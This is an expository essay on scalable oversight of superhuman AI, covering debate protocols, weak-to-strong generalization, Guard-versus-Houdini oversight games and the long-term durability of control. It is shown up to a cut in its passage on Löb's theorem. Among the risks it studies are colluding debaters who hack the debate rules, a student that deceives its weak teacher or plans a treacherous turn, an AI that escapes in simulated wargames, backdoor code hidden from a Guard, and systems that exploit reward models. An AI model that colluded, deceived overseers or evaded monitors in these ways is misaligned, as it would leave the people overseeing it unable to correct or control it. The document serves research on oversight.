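No single prover can efficiently convince an overseer that an expert would answer yes to an even number of a million questions, because she cannot tell where to look for a false answer. A second machine could show her where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to do this. Two systems receive the same question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave her the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

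"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems asked where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but she can check both. She doesn't need to hear about beaches and prices too, because each system pursues the argument most likely to win. Similarly, a beginner at Go who can't assess any of a champion's moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

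The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether this is true for human judges, but they proved a version of the claim for an idealised judge.

### Halving the dispute

Their theorem replaces the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. When both sides play optimally, the program reaches the right verdict on every question in PSPACE, the same class that Shamir's method covers with one prover. This works because anyone can convert such a question into a game, a little like Hex, in which one side can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play this game, and the side with the true answer has a winning reply to every move. The judge only has to know the rules and see who won.

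Shamir's method fails when a step requires asking an oracle, such as an expert. Debate still works with any oracle, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step and the judge can then ask the oracle about that step herself.

Suppose two machines disagree about how many of 1,048,576 questions an expert would answer yes to. The proposer's total is 611,204 and the challenger's is 611,203. In each round, both give their running count at the midpoint of the disputed range of questions. If the counts agree, there must be a disagreement in the later half, and if they differ, there must be one in the earlier half.

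| Round | Midpoint | Proposer's count | Challenger's count | Questions left in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 305,817 | 305,817 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | 458,511 | 458,510 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | 382,140 | 382,140 | 131,072 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | 408,166 | 408,166 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the machines agree about the first 700,001 questions and disagree about question 700,002. The judge asks the expert that one question and learns from the answer which machine was wrong. An honest machine wins from either side by giving the true count every time, whatever the other one does. The same method works for any calculation without random steps if the machines compare the computer's whole memory instead of a count. A calculation of 2<sup>100</sup> steps would take 100 rounds.

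The judge can decide after reading even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and the debate that she has to read. In its cross-examination method, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other gives the location of an alleged error. If the calculation is a circuit of 2<sup>20</sup> simple logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate is in dispute, then three more for the gate's output and two inputs. The paper applies this method to the judge's own work to prove that, whenever debate can settle a question, she needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

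They say the judge needs to read about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit, because a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> places where she might look. The maximum depends on how much work the judge would have had to do in the original debate. If that work took a circuit of a trillion gates, the maximum is still only about 43 bits.

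All of this assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest machine can give the right count at every midpoint only if it has already done the whole calculation. Every known method for doing that takes exponential time on the hardest questions in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither machine can find

*Debate update*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes and Christiano, describes how debate can go wrong even when the debaters are equally strong. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges. According to BlueDot's audio version of the post, they fixed several problems with the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this "obfuscated argument" problem.

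Prime numbers provide an example. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The proposer splits the claim into two smaller ones, that no number in the lower half of the possible range is a factor and that no number in the upper half is. A standard test shows the challenger almost at once that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. The challenger therefore knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. It has to guess, and the claim it picks is split again, for about a thousand rounds. If it guesses wrong once, the judge ends up checking a number that is not a factor, and the proposer wins.

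The liar has not found the factors either. It only had to divide an easy question into hard ones. An unlimited challenger would find the factors, so the original theorem is correct, but it gives no protection when the challenger is as limited as the liar. In this example, the challenger could show the judge the standard test instead, if the rules allowed it to make its own argument. In other cases, a machine may detect that a claim is false but be unable to easily show a person why.

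### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making the proposer write out its complete reasoning in steps small enough for a person to check any of them. The challenger can then find a flaw by going through the steps. For an argument with T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

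People disagree and change their minds, so a calculation that relies on human judgement involves chance. A liar could choose each chance event so that it looked plausible on its own while the final result was very improbable. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the proposer therefore gives a probability for each uncertain step, and the two debaters jointly generate the random number that decides it, so that neither can choose the outcome.

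In one example, the debate is about whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one published study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. The challenger disputes the estimate and stops the debate. Human raters then read the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The number of raters depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to changes in the answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most K points. The number of questions the judge asks grows with K<sup>2</sup>, so the protocol is of little use for a result that depends delicately on thousands of judgements. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed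 question, though a more careful analysis could probably reduce this a great deal.

A larger drawback is the length of the written argument. A programmer under this rule would have to document how and why every piece of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later forum post, notes that the version a person could check may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. This is a serious limitation for superintelligence, because people would most want help with conclusions they could not have followed step by step.

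### Estimates in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets the prover divide its claim into smaller claims. The other machine, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither machine can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

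In the example of the 600-digit number, the prover might divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false, so it can give each a probability of 99.9 per cent. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it loses because it cannot point to a range where the estimator is badly wrong.

An honest prover with a real prime could lose in the same way. The estimator might again give each claim 99.9 per cent when the right figure is 100, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point is too small for the prover to win on. The protocol cannot tell which of these delicate arguments are true, so it rejects them all. The prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this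 requirement is natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on exact values for many imprecise judgements. One stable argument is enough, even if the prover could have made many unstable ones.

An honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can solve each part of it. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, but it may still lose on some questions. It also needs computing power comparable to the prover's. Its strategy has to suit one particular prover, and the proof constructs that strategy by playing the prover against itself many times. Overseers who trained a new prover would therefore need a new estimator.

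The history of this theorem is a reason for some caution. The first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. By contrast, a computer has checked the proof of the main 2023 theorem about uncertain human judgement, in a slightly different form.

### Paying for sensitivity

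In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer lists the ones that it says support the claim. The challenger picks one of these at random for closer examination. Its chance of finding a false entry, if the claim is wrong, depends on how large a majority the proposer has claimed:

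| Papers listed as supporting the claim | False entries needed to hide a wrong claim | Chance that one random pick finds a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

With 50 papers, a single false entry would be enough, and the challenger might have to examine all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let the challenger object that an argument is too sensitive. They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which in this example is one divided by the chance in the last column. If the overseer sets a limit of 4, the proposer may list 66 papers but loses immediately if it lists 55.

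Whether a particular paper is sound may depend on 99 further claims, each of which may depend on 99 more, and so on. The challenger has to pick a false claim in every layer, so with d layers its chance of exposing a liar is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With a limit of ρ = 4 and five layers, that is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, the overseer would need about 4,700 debates, each ending in one question to a person, to have a 99 per cent chance of exposing the liar. Checking everything would take 99<sup>5</sup> questions, or about 9.5 billion.

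A less sensitive argument needs far fewer debates. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same argument if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions, because the challenger and the judge together need at least roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> answers. Reducing that number would require knowing more about how people reach their judgements.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the estimator's, and an honest strategy is best for each machine whatever the other does. The challenger only has to calculate how sensitive the argument is and make random choices with the right probabilities, so it doesn't need to know which claims are true. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an overseer could write a short program to do this herself. She then wouldn't need a second machine she could trust, a considerable advantage over every earlier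 form of debate.

### If both machines lie

The earlier protocols all fail if neither debater argues for the truth. Suppose both machines had said the expert's total was 611,204 when it was really 611,203. They would have had no dispute to narrow down, and the judge would have accepted the false answer without asking the expert anything. Guan and colleagues object that scalable oversight matters most when people do not know whether they can trust any AI model.

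Irving and colleagues expected competition to prevent such agreements. Two machines that care only about winning cannot both benefit from an agreement, because one machine's gain is the other's loss. They warned against rewarding both machines whenever both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

This is a good argument as long as the machines want nothing except to win debates. A system trained to win might come to want something else too, such as less human supervision, and two systems could both get that by approving each other's work. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters, so that neither is too strong for the other, but copies of one network are especially likely to share any unintended goal. They also consider a machine that breaks into the software running the debate and changes the rules so that both machines always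 win. The other machine could win the current debate by reporting this, but it would do so only if it preferred that one win to winning every debate from then on.

Training could fail even if the debaters don't collude. They might learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. If one of them started lying again, it would win for a while.

The machines can be any amount stronger than the judge, as long as one debater is honest and capable enough. In the versions of debate that don't involve chance, an honest debater never loses, so an overseer could use these debates indefinitely to decide which answers to accept. But she would have to replace the debaters as technology improved, and each new pair might collude. Unless that risk fell fast enough from one pair to the next, some pair would eventually collude.

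A truthful debater can still mislead in subtler ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe. It could do so with evidence that also suggests someone neglected the maintenance, which nobody asked about. The verdict would be correct, but the debater would also have influenced the judge's beliefs about something else. They prove that in the 2023 protocol such influence can build up over a long debate while barely affecting the debater's chance of winning. They propose checking for a slant that persists over many steps. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it does not rule out every other strategy. An overseer who controls which answers she accepts may therefore have much less control over what she learns during the debate.

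### Experiments with judges

In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues used a digit classifier as the judge, the same one that Guan and colleagues later used as their oracle. When the classifier was given six inked pixels chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two search programs with access to the whole image chose the pixels instead. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest program won 85.2 per cent of the debates.

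The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could instead win by getting the judge to accept any false digit, the honest program's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent. The most successful lies passed other digits off as an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have ink. Both programs searched for the best pixel with full access to the judge rather than learning to debate, so the experiment showed what nearly perfect play can achieve but not whether training would produce it.

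In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer hard questions about a text they had not read, after following a debate between two people who had read it and could quote from it. These judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and using the most convincing.

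Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weak language models as judges. Debate gave better results than a single adviser assigned a side at random. But it clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, the results were mixed. A superintelligence would have information its judge lacks and would also reason better, and these experiments provide much less evidence that debate makes up for the difference in reasoning.

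In the main version of all three experiments, the researchers assigned one debater to argue for the correct answer. This let them measure whether truth has an advantage in a debate, but not whether two machines would argue for it if they could choose which answer to defend.

Irving and colleagues also worried that people might simply believe whichever side they already agreed with. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this in 2025 with disputed factual claims about Covid-19. People who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10 percentage points more accurate in judging the claims than people who consulted one system. The gain was about 15 points for people who already held mainstream views about the disease, but only about 5 for sceptics, who started out with mistaken beliefs.

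Developers have also used something like debate to train models. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 mathematical system trained using one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a proof is already a written argument in small steps, which is the form the 2023 protocol requires.

Most of these experiments used free-form arguments, without the rules the theorems require. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few checks as their theorem predicts.

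## Weak supervision and chains of overseers

An overseer who uses interactive proofs or debate checks a stronger system's answers after it has produced them. She could also try to influence the system earlier, by training it on her own answers. But she is worse at the task than the system could be, so some of her answers are wrong. A system that imitated her perfectly would repeat her mistakes, so she has to hope that it learns what she meant instead.

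### Students that outdo their teachers

Researchers at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with a small AI model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on a task with correct answers.
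2. The teacher labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. They trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the teacher and the second copy the student had recovered:

(student − teacher) / (second copy − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the second copy 90 per cent and the student 75 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

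The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, and students recovered more than 20 per cent even with very weak teachers. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. This is discouraging for AI safety, because developers use models that predict human preferences, called reward models, to train other models.

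Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. When they also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even if these contradicted the teacher, the largest student taught by the smallest teacher recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap on a typical language task, up from about 25 per cent. But none of their methods worked on all three kinds of task.

More recent results on small models look much better. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two Anthropic researchers spent a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Claude agents then worked on it for five more days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results disappeared in production. The agents also had access to an evaluation server, and calculating the share of the gap recovered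 requires correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would often lack.

### The geometry of disagreement

It may seem odd that a student can learn more from a teacher than the teacher knows. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their theorem is about tasks where each answer is a number, such as predicting house prices, and it measures errors by the average squared difference. It states that

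student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

This can be explained by picturing each possible set of answers as a point in a room, where the squared distance between two points is the error of one set measured against the other. The sets of answers that the student can produce make up the floor. The true answers are on the floor too, because the student could in principle learn the task perfectly, but the teacher's answers are somewhere above it. Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the teacher's answers, which is directly below them.

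Suppose the teacher is 4 metres above the floor and the student ends up 3 metres from the truth. Measured as squared distances, the misfit is 16 and the student's error is 9. By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher's error is 4<sup>2</sup> + 3<sup>2</sup> = 25. The student has lost the part of the teacher's error that pointed away from the floor, because none of the answers it could give would reproduce that part.

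The floor can also have edges, as long as it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The closest point to the teacher may then be on an edge. At that point, the angle between the directions to the teacher and to the truth is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could get closer to the teacher by taking a small step towards the truth, but the student is already at the closest point. When the angle is above 90 degrees, the student's gain is larger than the misfit.

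Convexity is a reasonable assumption if engineers retrain only the last layer of a neural network, but not if they retrain all of it. The theorem also assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues proved a weaker version for a student that has finite data and can only approximate the truth. If the student's lowest possible error is ε and it trains on n labels, the guarantee loosens by terms proportional to √ε and 1/n<sup>1/4</sup>. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to tasks where the answers are categories.

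This theorem guarantees a gain only if the student cannot reproduce its teacher's answers exactly, mistakes included, because otherwise the misfit is zero. A wider capability gap therefore has two opposite effects, since a more capable student is more likely to be able to represent the truth but also the teacher's mistakes.

A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their results may be too optimistic, since their large models had not practiced imitating small ones. They found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but students with long experience of their teachers might not show the same pattern. Their other reason is that the large models had probably seen people doing similar tasks in their original training data, whereas nobody can write examples of superhuman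 work for a superintelligence to train on.

There may also be a limit to how much a student can improve. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple two-layer networks in which the student is stronger because it is wider. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. This matches a lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025. In other cases, the student does not improve at all.

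### When weak labels do harm

A student can also end up worse than its teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students that learn in a linear way. If the truth is not on the floor, then

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can reproduce

They describe two cases in which the teachers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For example, suppose the teacher's error consists of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can reproduce only the error of 1, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can reproduce only the error of 4, its total error is 2 + 4 = 6, so using the teacher directly would have been better.

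An overseer without correct answers may be unable to tell whether training on a teacher's labels helped. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds with the same teachers, labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without correct answers, any method of deciding whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds, however many unlabelled examples it uses.

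A few correct answers can be enough to choose among several teachers. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student. An overseer can sometimes get correct answers by waiting, for example if the student forecasts the weather. But if the student judges whether a new technology will be safe in 30 years, the overseer will get them too late.

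Unfamiliar situations make weak labels worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. The student trained on those labels did worse than the teacher for 11 of the 19. They compare this to a radiologist reading images from an unfamiliar machine. Human overseers of a superintelligence would often be in this position, because they would want its help with things nobody has done before.

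Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several teachers. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. This helps if some teachers handle unfamiliar data better than others, but it is unreliable if they all make the same mistake. As Li and Cai point out, disagreements between teachers do not reveal errors they all share, and all human overseers may share some errors.

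More labels do not necessarily help either. Burns and colleagues found that when students were much stronger than their teachers, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes, even before seeing every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that stopping early is crucial when there are many labels. Under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels does not converge to the truth, however many labels it sees.

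### A student with aims of its own

All of these theorems assume that the student fits the labels as well as it can and later answers in the same way, so they don't cover a student that resists. A system planning a treacherous turn could give the answers its overseer wanted during training, and the inequality would not apply to what it did afterwards.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, a student that disagrees with its teacher is closer to the truth than the teacher is. An overseer cannot assume this when a stronger system contradicts her, because it might be mistaken or lying. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the concern that a strong student could behave well on matters its teacher understands and deceive the teacher on the rest. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures how often a strong model is confidently wrong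 where the weak one is uncertain, and calls this "blind-spot deception". A high rate is a useful warning sign, but an honest, overconfident student would produce one too.

A student that predicts human preferences well on average may also be a poor guide for training another system. That system would search for answers that the student rates too highly, and a strong one could be very good at finding them. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate the reward models were, and left it to future work to test whether such models would hold up when used to train another system.

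Training on weak labels can therefore give the overseer some influence over how accurate a system is on examples like those it learned from. This is useful because a reliable assistant could help her with many other forms of oversight, but it places no binding limit on the system.

### Guards and Houdinis

If the gap in capability is too large for direct oversight, the overseer could divide it into smaller ones. She could oversee a system slightly more capable than herself, use that system to oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each controller in this chain is a little weaker than what it controls, whereas Yampolskiy's regress requires every controller to be at least as smart as what it controls.

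Burns and colleagues tried a short chain in which each student taught the next, with two models between the first teacher and the final student. The chain recovered more of the gap on chess puzzles, where students had learned little from much weaker teachers. It made only a small difference on language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, developed a theory of when chains work. Tegmark is one of the paper's four authors. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles against each other and gave each model two ratings, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

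1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website that rates chatbots by people's votes. In their model, a system's skill at a game starts to improve only after its general ability reaches some minimum. Its skill then rises steadily and eventually levels off.

They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Skill levels off in this game because a perfect strategy exists. The first player can always bring the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, whatever the other player adds, so anyone who knows the strategy and goes first will win, even a child playing a superintelligence.

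The four games they used to represent oversight are harder:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five players have to identify a hidden enemy among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge has to pick the true side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find out whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Houdini | 10.0% |
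| Wargames | stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

The gap is in general ability, and each estimate uses the number of links that gives the best result. The figure for debate looks the most hopeful, partly because a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Engels and colleagues did not run any chains, so these estimates are extrapolated from lines they fitted to single games. The models they tested are now old and had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377. No two were more than 274 points apart, so even a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The games are also much simpler than real oversight. In Backdoor Code, for example, more capable models were better at producing hidden flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to detect. A system that was better at hiding them could change the result completely.

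Using the games as links in a chain raises a further problem. The theory assumes that once a Guard has won, the Houdini becomes the trusted Guard of the next link. But a Guard that finds a hidden flaw in a program has shown that the Houdini is untrustworthy. Somebody still has to make the Houdini trustworthy, and the games do not test whether anyone can.

### When more links help

The formula for ratings shows why dividing a gap into smaller steps can reduce the chance of successful oversight. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that two systems of equal ability are evenly matched. A Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, of the time. With four links of 100 points each, the Guard at each link wins about 36 per cent of the time. But all four have to win, and the chance of that is 0.36<sup>4</sup>, or about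 1.7 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best under these assumptions.

The result changes if the task favours the Guard. Suppose that the Guard has a head start, so that it usually beats a Houdini of equal general ability. For the same gap of 400 points, the chance that every link holds is:

| Guard's head start | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
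| none | 9% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The gain from extra links is small here, but it grows with the gap. With a head start of 800 points and a gap of 1,200, a single Guard succeeds 9 per cent of the time and a chain of seven links succeeds 83 per cent. A chain can therefore extend an advantage that overseers already have over systems of equal ability, but it cannot create one. In some tasks the advantage is so large that nobody needs a chain. For example, a verifier using the sum-check protocol catches almost every lie from a prover of any strength.

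The calculation multiplies the chances that each link holds, which is correct only if the links are independent. If one weakness tends to make several links fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. But a Guard might also approve a slightly flawed system, which might then be a worse Guard than its rating suggests. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make the errors larger or smaller.

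A chain that has to keep up with ever more capable systems needs a growing head start. With a fixed head start of 800 points, a Guard still loses about 1 per cent of the time to a Houdini only slightly more capable than itself, so a long enough chain will break. If the head start grew by about 120 points at each link, the risk would halve each time, and the chain would have a good chance of lasting forever. In the fitted lines for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the head start does grow, because Guards gain more than Houdinis from general ability. But these lines cannot continue indefinitely if skill eventually levels off, as the same model allows.

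### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the Compton constant. The name comes from a story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first atomic test after colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. They suggest that better versions of their games could provide an estimate of the constant.

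PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark calculated the Compton constant to be about 90 per cent. He wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate it too, and said it was not enough for them to say "we feel good about it".

Asking companies for a number is reasonable because they would have to state their assumptions. But the 90 per cent figure is much less certain than the wartime estimate, which relied on known physics. The success rates in the games depend on a few outdated models and on how far someone extends a straight-line trend. They could as easily be too pessimistic as too optimistic, because overseers might choose tasks that favour them far more than Mafia does.

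The Compton constant covers one attempt to oversee a superintelligence. If companies made such attempts at regular intervals, the risk would build up as it does for safeguards that can fail each year. Engels and colleagues define the control half-life as the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure, the half-life is 69 years with one attempt a year and less than six years with one a month. Companies could therefore lengthen the half-life by building new systems less often, even if they got no better at overseeing each one.

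## Control that must last: self-modification and successors

Building new systems less often lengthens the half-life of control but does not make it permanent. If the risk of failure stays at 0.1 per cent a year, an overseer's safeguards have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

### How fast the risk must fall

Let r<sub>t</sub> be the chance that control fails in year t, given that it has held until then. The chance that it never fails is

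(1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>)(1 − r<sub>3</sub>)…

When the risks are small, this is close to e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …)</sup>. This is why control can last forever only if the yearly risks have a finite sum. A risk that shrinks towards zero may still shrink too slowly, as a comparison of 1%/t<sup>2</sup> with 1%/t shows:

| Years | Chance that control has held, with risk 1%/t<sup>2</sup> | Chance that control has held, with risk 1%/t |
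|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 86.6% |
| forever | 98.4% | 0 |

The chance in the last column eventually falls to zero, but it takes about 10<sup>30</sup> years to fall to one half. Remmelt Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines "long term" as perpetuity in theory and over a thousand years in practice. Safeguards with a risk of 1%/t are certain to fail eventually, but they have a 93 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Proving that control cannot last forever therefore does not prove that it will fail within any period people care about.

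A clean record alone does not lower the estimated risk fast enough to expect control to last indefinitely. Suppose an overseer knows that the yearly risk is constant and treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After t years without a failure, she should put the risk for the next year at 1/(t + 2). After 100 such years, the chance of another 100 is about one half. To expect better odds, she needs a reason to think that the risk itself is falling.

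Extra safeguards could make the yearly risk of losing control fall over time. If each safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and control fails only when all of them fail at once, two safeguards give a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Keeping the risk in year t at 1%/t<sup>2</sup> takes only four safeguards in year 10, six in year 100 and eight in year 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a system trying to escape would look for one flaw that defeats them all.

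Yampolskiy divides control methods into those that limit what a system can do, such as shut-off mechanisms and restricted environments, and those that shape its goals. He reports general agreement that limits on what a system can do are temporary at best. If that is right, lasting control depends on a system that has no motive to escape and stays that way as it rewrites itself. In the best case, the system would create only successors with the same limits and could prove that it does, so the risk would not grow with the number of successors.

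### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own axioms

In a 2013 forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky announced a draft paper on this problem, written with Marcello Herreshoff. They modelled "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Trusting a successor is difficult because it may be smarter than the agent that builds it. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on what they call Vingean reflection. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A less intelligent agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, as someone can expect a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will play. A human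 overseeing a smarter AI is in the same position.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component proposes an action, together with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the action if it can verify the proof, and otherwise uses the fallback. Anyone who believes the axioms behind the proofs can be confident that this agent never does worse than the fallback, much as an overseer can rely on proof-carrying code.

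Now suppose that the proposed action is to replace the agent with a new version of the same design, using the same axioms, T. The agent can read the new version's code and see that it will do something other than the fallback only if T proves that this is at least as good. To approve the replacement, the agent needs one more step, which is that if T proves such a claim, the claim is true. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this step out. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some claim φ, then T already proves φ:

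1. By Gödel's method, write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
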